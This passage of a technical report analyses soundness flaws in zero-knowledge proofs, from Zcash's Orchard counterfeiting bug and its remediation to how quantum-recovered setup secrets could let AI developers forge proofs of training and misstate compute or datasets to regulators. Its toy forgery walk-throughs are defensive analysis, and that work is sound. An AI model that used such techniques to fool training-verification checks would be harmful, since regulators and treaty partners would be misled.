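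The consequence is clear in a simplified version where the prover can choose the base for the whole multiplication. Suppose the base is 4G and the key is 7, so the second point is 28G. With that base, a false key of 10 would give 40G and fail the check. But a cheating prover can divide 28 by 10 in the field, which gives 23, and use 23G as the base. The check then passes because 10 × 23 = 230, which equals 28 in the field. This also works on a real curve, because dividing a point by a known number is easy.

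The false key matters because Orchard derives a note's nullifier from related key material. An owner could use a different false key each time to give the same note a new nullifier and spend it again. A thief who had learned the contents of someone else's note could also spend it without the owner's spending key.

The bug had existed since Orchard opened in May 2022. Engineers at ZODL, a Zcash development company, led the repair. Live Bitcoin News' *Zcash emergency upgrade fixes critical bug as ZEC eyes 610 breakout* describes private talks with miners and exchanges from 31 May and a first attempt to freeze Orchard that ran into trouble. A second attempt succeeded early on 2 June, and the network began rejecting every transaction that touched Orchard. On 3 June a hard fork, a rule change that every node had to adopt, added the missing constraint and reopened the pool. The engineers needed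 a fork because changing the circuit also changes its verification key.

Zcash's currency, ZEC, fell from about $624 on 4 June to about $309 on 5 June, according to Ivezic in *Six Teams Shipped the Same ZK Verifier Bug*. The investor Arthur Hayes sold all his ZEC that day, which hastened the fall.

### Why the proofs hold no evidence

An Orchard forger would have run the ordinary proving software with false private inputs. This would produce a genuine proof that some private values satisfy the faulty circuit, and zero-knowledge would hide those values. The false nullifiers would also look like legitimate ones. The GitHub Advisory Database notes that analysts could search for transactions that seem to duplicate notes and then merge them, but that normal activity varies too much for such a search to be conclusive.

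Forged BCTV14 proofs can have exactly the same distribution as honest ones. An honest prover mixes random numbers into three of the proof's eight points, so each of the three is equally likely to be any point in the group. The five checks then determine the other five points. The forger shifts one of the three, A, by a fixed amount, which leaves it uniformly random. The other five points satisfy the same checks, so the forged proof can't be distinguished from an honest one.

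This assumes the forger starts from a fresh proof of their own and never publishes it. If they instead altered A and A′ in another person's proof, the other six points would stay the same, and anyone could find the matching pair.

In other systems too, a forgery is undetectable if the forger randomly chooses everything an honest prover would choose at random, and the verifier's equations fix the rest. Groth16 meets this condition exactly, and PLONK meets it to within the negligible margin that Sefranek calculated. The people who forged proofs against Veil and Foom didn't need to randomize them this way, since they weren't trying to hide.

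Fuchsbauer proved that Groth16 can keep its zero-knowledge property even if a dishonest party chose the parameters, and that a common version of Pinocchio can do so with four extra points. This protects honest users, but it also prevents investigators from seeing the private data behind suspicious proofs.

Zcash's developers therefore had to rely on circumstantial evidence. In 2019 they pointed out that few people had the expertise to find the flaw and that they had seen no unusually large transfers. MIT Technology Review's *A cryptocurrency company's covert bug fix has confusing legal implications* reports that they also conceded they couldn't be sure. In 2026 Wilcox and colleagues argued that leading cryptographers had missed the Orchard flaw for years and that Hornby had probably found it before any attackers did.

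They are probably right in both cases, though they had an interest in reassuring the market. The argument that such flaws are hard to find will be less convincing next time. One day after a new AI model came out, Hornby found a flaw that experts had missed for four years, and attackers can use such models too.

### Counting what enters and leaves

Zcash has one check on its money supply that doesn't depend on the proofs. Transfers within a shielded pool are private, but the amounts entering and leaving it are public, so anyone can calculate the pool's balance. Electric Coin Company's *Turnstile Enforcement Against Counterfeiting* calls this the turnstile and describes a rule the company introduced in 2019, after the first flaw. Nodes must reject any block that would make a pool's balance negative.

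A contributor to the forum thread *Zcash Counterfeiting Vulnerability Successfully Remediated* compares the pool to a bucket. Suppose people have put in 100 ZEC and a forger creates another 50 inside:

| Event | Public balance | Notes that honest users hold |
|---|---|---|
| Honest users deposit 100 | 100 | 100 |
| The forger withdraws 50 counterfeit ZEC | 50 | 100 |
| Honest users withdraw 50 | 0 | 50 |
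| Honest users try to withdraw the rest | rejected | 50 |

The turnstile keeps the total supply correct, but honest users lose 50 ZEC. Nobody notices until the last step, which may come years after the forgery. A forger can also deposit real coins and withdraw the same number of counterfeits, which leaves the balance unchanged.

An attempt to withdraw more than the pool's balance would show that something had gone wrong, but a positive balance doesn't rule out forgery. When Shielded Labs disclosed the Orchard flaw, the pool held more than 4 million ZEC, according to The Defiant's *Shielded Labs proposes new Zcash upgrade to prove ZEC supply*. If a forger had already withdrawn a million counterfeit ZEC, honest users would have held notes worth over 5 million, and the public balance would have looked the same. Theft doesn't affect the count, because the thief spends a real note once. The owner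 finds out when the note turns out to be spent.

A planned Zcash upgrade can't prove that no one exploited the flaw. A commenter on Schneier on Security's *Critical Zcash Vulnerability Found and Fixed* (2026) said it would let anyone prove this, and so disputed the claim that nobody could ever know. If every honest owner withdrew successfully, the turnstile would show that no counterfeits had left at their expense. But some owners have surely lost their keys. If their notes are worth 100,000 ZEC, a forger could withdraw 100,000 counterfeit ZEC, and every owner who still has their keys could still withdraw in full. ZODL's *What is the turnstile in Zcash?* says only that no more than the correct amount can circulate.

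### Old proofs after a break

Renz's 2026 analysis, which Ivezic summarises, separates two consequences of a quantum break. In forward forgery, an attacker makes new false proofs, and a verifier still in use accepts them. Retroactive trust erosion affects honest proofs made long before the break. Once anyone could have forged such a proof, the proof alone no longer shows that its statement is true.

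An old proof can still be good evidence if its date can be trusted. If a proof existed in 2026 and nobody could compute the relevant logarithm before 2030, its maker can't have used that logarithm to forge it. On a blockchain whose history is still secure, a proof's position in the chain shows that it existed by a certain date. A company's own files don't establish this, since the company could have made the proof yesterday and labelled it 2026.

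Evidence of a proof's date must also remain reliable once a quantum computer can forge elliptic-curve signatures, so a timestamp that depends on one is no use. A safer method is to hash the proof, its public inputs and the verification key together and publish the hash where many independent people keep copies. Shor's algorithm doesn't help anyone find a different proof with the same hash.

People also need to know when forgery became possible, but the owner of the first quantum computer capable of it may keep the machine secret. A cautious reader would therefore trust only proofs dated well before the first public demonstration of such a computer.

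A proof's date doesn't make it more trustworthy if the flaw was there from the beginning. Anyone who knew about the missing Orchard constraint could have exploited it from the pool's first day, so an Orchard proof from 2023 is no more reliable than one from May 2026. Only evidence from outside the proof system, such as the turnstile's count or the hidden data itself, can then help show whether forgery occurred.

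Zcash's software now has two verification keys for Orchard, one for the faulty circuit and one for the repaired circuit. Nodes need the old key to check the blockchain's history, but the network no longer accepts new proofs under it. Ivezic advises organisations to decide in advance whether an old proof still counts if it was valid under the verifier of its day, or whether it must pass the current verifier. Under the second policy, every old statement needs a new proof, which only someone who still has the private data can make.

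### The move to Ironwood

Repairing the circuit stopped new forgeries but left any existing counterfeits in Orchard. Zcash therefore opened a new pool, Ironwood, on 28 July 2026 at block 3,428,143. The developers supported the new pool with more than 2,700 computer-checked theorems about the integrity of its balance. These theorems depend on stated cryptographic assumptions.

From that block on, users can still rearrange their Orchard notes or withdraw money, but no transaction may increase the pool's balance, a rule documented in Zcash Foundation's *orchard_value_balance_non_negative*. All withdrawals pass through the turnstile, so at most the legitimate amount can reach Ironwood.

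About 3.66 million ZEC, worth nearly $1.7 billion, was in Orchard at the time. The Block's *Zcash activates Ironwood upgrade, launching new shielded pool after Orchard vulnerability* reported 40,207 ZEC in Ironwood soon after the launch. Ivezic cites about 176,000 by the end of the first day and more than 1.5 million by mid-August, some of it from other pools. Moving is voluntary, but if counterfeits exist, the owners who wait longest will bear the loss, so honest owners and any forger both have a reason to move early.

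Older pools empty slowly. Smith (2026), in *Zcash Developers Urge $300M Move From Legacy Sapling Pool*, reports that Sapling still held about $300 million in late November, and that developers want users to leave partly because of quantum computers. A pool closed to deposits still uses its verifier, because every withdrawal needs a proof. A forger with a quantum computer could withdraw the remaining balance of Sapling or Orchard, and the turnstile would stop them only when that balance reached zero. To prevent this, Zcash would have to refuse withdrawals too, which is the switch-off that Hopwood and Grigg call for.

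### Retiring a verifier before it fails

Ironwood launched in an emergency, 60 days after the flaw was discovered, and kept the Halo 2 proof system. Renz estimates that replacing a proof system takes three to five years, so a project that began in December 2026 would finish between late 2029 and late 2031. Dallaire-Demers and colleagues forecast that the first 256-bit logarithm could be computed as early as 2027, so even a project that begins now could finish too late.

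How much work a project faces depends on where the vulnerable part sits. Renz divides a proof system into four layers: the equations that describe the computation, the commitments, the logic of the protocol, and the method that removes live challenges together with the assumptions behind it. The Orchard flaw was in the first layer, where engineers could add the missing constraint and keep everything else. Shor's algorithm mostly attacks the second. Renz then asks what the attack does to the system as a whole:

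| Effect of a quantum computer | Examples | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Structural break | Groth16, Halo 2 | a different proof system |
| Break in a replaceable part | PLONK with KZG | a new commitment scheme, with a new prover, verifier and audit |
| Gradual weakening | hash-based systems | longer hashes and more random checks |

He also considers whether operators can replace the verifier. Some have a working procedure, some must first persuade many independent parties, and some have no way to do it. Sapling falls into his worst category, total collapse, because the break is structural and the whole network must agree to change the verifier.

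Renz recommends running the old and new verifiers in parallel. During that period, both kinds of proof must refer to the same public inputs and the same account states before and after, and the operators can test the new verifier on real traffic. Ivezic adds that operators should publish the end date and rehearse the procedure.

The period when operators accept either kind of proof has to end before the break, because a forger will submit the old kind. Operators could instead require both proofs for every statement. The new verifier, if sound, would then reject false statements, but every user would have to upgrade at once and produce two proofs for each statement, even though the old one would add no security after the break.

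Operators also tend to put off the end date. The US standards agency NIST began phasing out SHA-1, an old hash function, in 2011, and researchers published the first collision in 2017. Many systems still supported SHA-1 for years afterwards. On the web, a few browser makers forced the change by refusing SHA-1 certificates. Ivezic points out that nobody has that power over a verifier built into a blockchain's rules.

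A company or regulator that archives training proofs should treat them the same way. For each proof, it should record the public inputs, the exact verifier and its parameters, and publish a hash of the whole entry while forging such proofs is still infeasible. Then a later quantum computer won't cast doubt on the old entries, although a flaw in the training circuit still could. The archive's keeper should stop using a vulnerable verifier for new entries well before anyone can break it, even if auditors keep a copy to check old ones. Training has no equivalent of Zcash's turnstile, because no public total has to balance. The nearest substitute is to keep the data, weights and random numbers under hash commitments, so that an auditor can open them and repeat part of the training, or make a new proof with a quantum-safe system. If the developer has deleted them, a proof without a trusted date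 will eventually be no stronger evidence than the developer's own claim.

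## Published proof-of-training systems: which are exposed and what a forgery could claim

Researchers have published several systems for proving AI training, but none can yet prove the full training run of a large language model. A quantum computer would let someone forge proofs in some of these systems but not others, depending mainly on the commitments each system uses.

### What the systems prove so far

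*zkDL* describes a company that proves its training to a government agency after the two have agreed on the network, the number of training steps and the learning rate. Each step takes less than a second to prove for an image network with 10 million parameters. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) presents Kaizen, which merges the proofs of successive steps into one. However long the training lasts, the final proof is 1.36 MB and takes about a tenth of a second to check. For another image network with 10 million parameters, proving takes 22 minutes per step, so a run of 10,000 steps would take five months to prove.

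Fine-tuning, which adapts an existing model, is easier to prove because developers can freeze the original weights and train only small added matrices. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that proves an adapted model came from a public starting model, by a declared procedure, on a committed dataset. Each step takes 17 to 31 seconds to prove, so one pass through 200,000 instructions and answers, about 3,000 steps, takes 14 to 26 hours on one machine. The proof uses approximations, so it accepts any update within a set tolerance of the correct one. Akgül and colleagues warn that a loose tolerance weakens the guarantee.

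ZKBoost, the system Melissaris and colleagues built for XGBoost, checks that every split in the finished decision trees was the best one available, without repeating the search for the best trees. On the largest dataset, with about 40,000 records, checking 100 trees took 53 minutes on a fast local network and required 154 GB of traffic between prover and verifier. In further tests with up to 200 trees, the time grew in proportion to the number of trees.

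zkLLMPoT, by Liang and colleagues, handles language models with up to 13 billion parameters because it leaves out the training and proves only how the finished model scores on the auditor's texts. They put the proving time at 131 seconds for a 512-token text. This figure adds up separate timings of the main operations on synthetic numbers, so it isn't the time for one complete proof of a real model.

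Meta's Llama 3.1, a large language model from 2024, has 405 billion parameters, about 40,000 times as many as the networks that zkDL and Kaizen handled.

### What a forger would need

| System | Largest demonstration | Commitments | What a quantum forger needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZkAudit | image classifier, 3.5 million parameters | KZG | τ |
| zkDL | image classifier, 10 million parameters | Pedersen, for lists of values | one relation between generators |
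| zkLLMPoT | finished language model, 13 billion parameters | Pedersen, for lists of values, on BLS12-381 | one relation between generators |
| Kaizen | image classifier, 10 million parameters | a mergeable polynomial commitment | depends on the scheme chosen |
| Verifiable Fine-Tuning | small matrices added to a language model | hash tree, optional Pedersen or KZG counters | depends on the proof system chosen |
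| ZKBoost | 200 decision trees | tags made with the verifier's private key | no reusable secret exists |

zkLLMPoT uses the same curve as Ethereum's ceremony, but it has no SRS, so Ethereum's τ would be useless against it. Its weak point is the relation between its hashed generators, as in Monero and Halo 2.

zkDL, Kaizen and zkLLMPoT all use a method called sumcheck, which reduces a claim about a long sum to a claim about one number. Take four weights in a table with rows (2, 3) and (4, 1). The polynomial T(X, Y) = 2 + 2X + Y − 4XY takes these four values when X and Y are each 0 or 1. To prove that the weights add up to 10, the developer first sends the polynomial T(X, 0) + T(X, 1), which here is the constant 5. The verifier checks that its values at 0 and 1 add up to 10, and then picks a random X, say 3. The developer sends T(3, Y) = 8 − 11Y, whose values at 0 and 1 must add up to the 5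 from the previous round. The verifier picks Y = 4. The only thing left to check is that T(3, 4) is −36, or 65 in the toy field.

The verifier can't compute T(3, 4) without the weights, so it needs an opening. The developer has committed to each row separately with two generators, G₁ and G₂. X = 3 gives the multipliers −2 and 3, so the verifier adds −2 times the first row's commitment to 3 times the second's and gets a commitment to the combined row (8, −3). Y = 4 gives the multipliers −3 and 4, and the developer uses an inner-product argument to show that the inner product of the combined row with (−3, 4) is 65.

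Now suppose the developer knows that G₂ = 5G₁ and wants to prove that the weights add up to 20:

| | Honest proof | Forged proof |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed sum of the weights | 10 | 20 |
| Polynomial sent in round 1 | 5 | 10 |
| Its value at X = 3 | 5 | 10 |
| Polynomial sent in round 2 | 8 − 11Y | 5 |
| Its value at Y = 4 | 65 | 5 |
| Combined row used in the opening | (8, −3) | (61, 47) |
| Commitment to that row | 94G₁ | 94G₁ |

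Every check passes, even though the forger lies in both rounds. The forger uses the relation only at the end, to replace one row with another that has the same commitment. A real proof needs many openings, but each is a separate argument, so the same relation works for all of them and the forger needs only one logarithm.

The security theorem by Liang and colleagues shows the same weakness. It limits a cheater's chance of success to the sum of three terms. The first, the combined error of sumcheck and the lookup tables, is less than 2^−209, and a quantum computer wouldn't change it. The other two, for the opening arguments and for computing a discrete logarithm, are about 2^−128 each on ordinary computers. Shor's algorithm raises the chance of computing the logarithm to nearly 1, so the theorem no longer guarantees anything.

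A forged zkLLMPoT proof could report a falsely low toxicity score, or a falsely high error on a novelist's text, which would suggest that the model hadn't memorised the text. An auditor who can also query the model could run the same texts and notice that the results differ.

Sumcheck also works with a version of KZG for polynomials in several variables, which has a separate secret exponent for each variable. A forger still needs only one of them. For two variables, the opening proof consists of two points, W₁ and W₂, and the verifier checks that

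C − y = W₁(τ₁ − 3) + W₂(τ₂ − 4)

where each letter stands for the number hidden in a point. Suppose C is 30G, and the forger knows that τ₁ is 7 but doesn't know τ₂. To claim the value 5, the forger sets W₂ to zero and W₁ to 25/4, which is 82 in the field. The check passes because 82 × 4 = 328, which equals 25.

Sumcheck itself contains no curve points, so Kaizen's exposure depends on the polynomial commitment it is used with. Akgül and colleagues leave a similar choice open. They commit to the dataset with a tree of hashes, but tested two ways of merging the proofs of individual training steps. One uses a pair of elliptic curves, as Zcash does, and Shor's algorithm would break it. The other uses STARKs, which rely on hashes. Even the hash-based version would be exposed if it used KZG to commit to its counters, which track totals such as the number of medical examples in the data. A forger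 with τ could then report false totals to an auditor, although the proofs of the training steps would still be sound.

ZKBoost's design also works with any general proof system, but Melissaris and colleagues implemented an interactive one in which the verifier holds a private key. Each committed value gets a tag, equal to the key times the value plus a random number that only the verifier knows. Working modulo 101, with a key of 9 and a random number of 20, the tag for the value 5 is 65. To change the value to 80, a cheating developer would have to change the tag to 33, which requires the key. Like the number h in Monero, the key would let someone change committed values, but no permanent public points determine it. If the software sets up the keys with elliptic curves, a quantum attacker might still find them, but would have to do so during each session.

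The drawback of this protection is that the verifier, who knows the key, could invent a convincing record of the whole session, so the record proves nothing to anyone else. Melissaris and colleagues list a publicly checkable version as future work. If that version uses Groth16 or KZG, it will have a setup secret, which ZKBoost doesn't have now.

Some interactive proofs are sound even against a prover with unlimited computing power. *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* (Das, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) presents one for calculations with rounding errors, like those in AI training. The verifier accepts a result that is close enough to the exact answer and almost always rejects one that is too far off. In the version that hides private inputs, the data the prover must send grows with the length of those inputs, which for a training run include the dataset. Short commitments avoid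 sending that much data, but soundness then depends on a computation being infeasible.

### A proposal to verify frontier training

Governance researchers want such proofs because rules based on computing power currently rely on developers' own reports. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) sets out a design for checking such reports, partly so that states would have it ready before they negotiate a treaty.

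Under this design, the developer publishes a hash of the training procedure, the dataset and the starting weights before training begins. During training, it publishes hashes of intermediate results from each step. The auditor installs devices that record and hash the traffic between the computers in the data centre. The auditor then picks steps at random, and the developer must prove that the declared procedure produced both the published hashes and the recorded traffic. Each proof also updates a running total of operations, which must stay below a declared limit.

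The proof covers the floating-point arithmetic that the chips actually performed. Proving all of it would take far too much computation, so the auditor checks 4,605 random entries of each large matrix. If at least 1% of the entries are wrong, the auditor misses the errors about once in 10^20 tries. If only 0.01% are wrong, the auditor catches them 37% of the time, so a small, targeted change could escape a single check.

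Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that their design would add 2% to 10% to the cost of a training run like Llama 3.1's, and that a working prototype is about 36 months away. That seems optimistic, because they list 13 unsolved problems and admit that one of them, proving the backward pass of training, could force a redesign. zkDL and Kaizen have proved the backward pass for models with a million parameters or more, although not with the chips' own floating-point arithmetic. The paper wrongly says that nobody has done this at that size. Earlier cost estimates were much higher. The paper cites one from 2025, by Mauricio Baker and others, that proofs would make training about 500,000 times more expensive.

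The proposal uses RISC Zero, a tool for proving that programs ran correctly, and merges the results into a single STARK of about 200 KB. Shor's algorithm gives no way to forge a STARK. But the main text doesn't discuss quantum attacks, and the design isn't tied to RISC Zero. An engineer who wanted a smaller proof could wrap the STARK in Groth16, as Google did with its proof about quantum circuits. The verifier would then check only the Groth16 proof, so anyone who could forge that wouldn't need a valid STARK.

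*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) checks randomly chosen training steps instead of proving every step, which Liu and Sharma consider usually too slow. The developer records a fingerprint of the weights, the data and the optimiser's state at every step in a chain of signed hashes, and software replays the chosen steps. This slows training by at most 19% for a model with 2 billion parameters. The system has no setup secret, but its signatures would have to be quantum-safe. The fast version also relies on a deliberately scrambled program that runs on the developer's own computers, and Liu and Sharma assume that the developer can't tamper with it.

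### One declaration, clause by clause

Suppose a developer tells a regulator that it trained a model on a particular dataset, with a particular procedure, using fewer than 10^25 operations. The training actually took 3.8 × 10^25 operations, as Llama 3.1's did, and included data that the developer hasn't declared. The developer knows the setup secret τ, and it publishes hashes of the weights, the dataset and the procedure, along with a proof that relies on KZG.

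*This model.* The hash ties the declaration to one set of weights. If the developer releases the weights, anyone can check that they match. If it only sells access to the model, the regulator has to inspect the servers to find out whether they run the declared weights, because a proof of training doesn't show which model customers use. With a forged proof, the developer can declare weights from any run, including the one that broke the limit.

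*On this dataset.* An inspector who obtains the declared data can recompute its hash and search it for banned material, but can't tell from the data whether the developer also used something else. An honest proof rules that out because it shows that the final weights were computed from the committed data alone. If the proof is forged, the declared dataset could be free of banned material and have little to do with what the model learned.

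*With this procedure.* As with ZkAudit, the forger can't change which procedure the proof is about, but doesn't have to follow it. A regulator could test this clause without relying on the proof by replaying some training steps. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues want developers to store the weights after every step, at least for a recent stretch of training (for a model as large as Llama 3.1, the weights from 100 steps take up 81 TB). They also want developers to make training exactly repeatable, which accounts for most of the added cost in their design. If the regulator picks steps at random and supervises the replay, a developer with an invented history would have to produce stored weights that follow from one another under the declared procedure.

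The forger can claim any total number of training operations, including one below 10^25, and the proof will pass. Hardware records are harder to fake. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips. Running at 40% of their rated speed of about 10^15 operations per second, these chips would need 18 days for 10^25 operations and 67 days for 3.8 × 10^25. Electricity bills, chip inventories or the auditor's own network devices could reveal the extra seven weeks of work. These records show how busy the chips were but not which model they were training, so the developer could attribute the extra work to a different project.

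The declaration doesn't include a claim that no other training took place, and even an honest proof couldn't show that, because a developer could always train a second model in an undeclared data centre. Liu and Sharma's system lets a verifier check whether a particular example was absent from training, but only for the recorded run. Regulators therefore need chip inventories and inspections whether or not anyone can forge proofs.

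Forgery still gives developers more to gain from cheating. Without it, a developer who breaks the limit can hide the large run, but must also carry out a smaller, compliant run to produce a valid proof. That proof covers only the weaker model, so the developer can't openly declare the stronger one compliant. With τ, the developer can skip the smaller run and forge a proof that the stronger model complies.

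### When only one side has the secret

A company that builds quantum computers or a government with a secret programme could be the first to recover τ. Google trains some of the most capable AI models and also builds quantum computers, so it could become the first developer able to forge proofs about its own training. Nothing suggests that it plans to, and its researchers published their estimate of the quantum computing resources needed to encourage people to move to quantum-safe systems. A regulator would still have to consider the possibility.

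Suppose countries A and B check each other's AI training with the same KZG parameters, and A secretly recovers τ. A can now forge proofs for whatever it declares about its own training, but it still learns the truth about B's because B's proofs are as reliable as before. A therefore has good reason to keep the secret, praise the proof system in public and resist replacing it.

B can't rule this out by asking, because A has no way to show that it doesn't know τ. A could easily show that it does, for example by proving an obviously false statement. Once B becomes suspicious, A's honest proofs lose their value too. The cheater might also be a company rather than a government. If a company in A bought τ, it could deceive its own regulator as well as B, and A's government would pass on the false declaration in good faith.

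New parameters wouldn't protect country B, because country A could recover the secret behind those too. A system like ZKBoost's would suit two countries better, because each would keep a private key for checking the other. But if B caught A cheating, B couldn't use the record of the session to convince other countries, since B could have made up the record. A treaty with many members therefore needs proofs that all of them can check.

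Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue against relying on special verification chips because only a handful of companies make them, and international verification can't depend on trusting any single firm's supply chain. A KZG-based system raises a similar problem, since each country would have to trust that no owner of a capable quantum computer had used it to recover the setup secret from the parameters. Hash-based proofs avoid this because they have no setup secret.

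### Nothing depends on these proofs yet

No regulator or treaty relies on proofs of training today, so concern about forging them is arguably premature. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues write that no technical means of checking developers' claims about training exists yet. Allen and colleagues conclude more generally that AI and cryptographic tools are still in the very early stages of meaningful integration. Someone who recovered τ now could use it to steal money, but would find hardly any official declarations about AI worth forging.

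The timing could change that, because a prototype that takes 36 months from June 2026 would arrive in mid-2029, within the period when Dallaire-Demers and colleagues expect the first 256-bit logarithm. A treaty would then have to rely on the system for years. The designers of training verification have no users yet, so they can avoid the kind of migration Zcash faces, which involves moving billions of dollars out of vulnerable pools while people are using them. If they choose hashes from the start, the main drawback is a larger proof, but two governments can easily exchange 200 KB.
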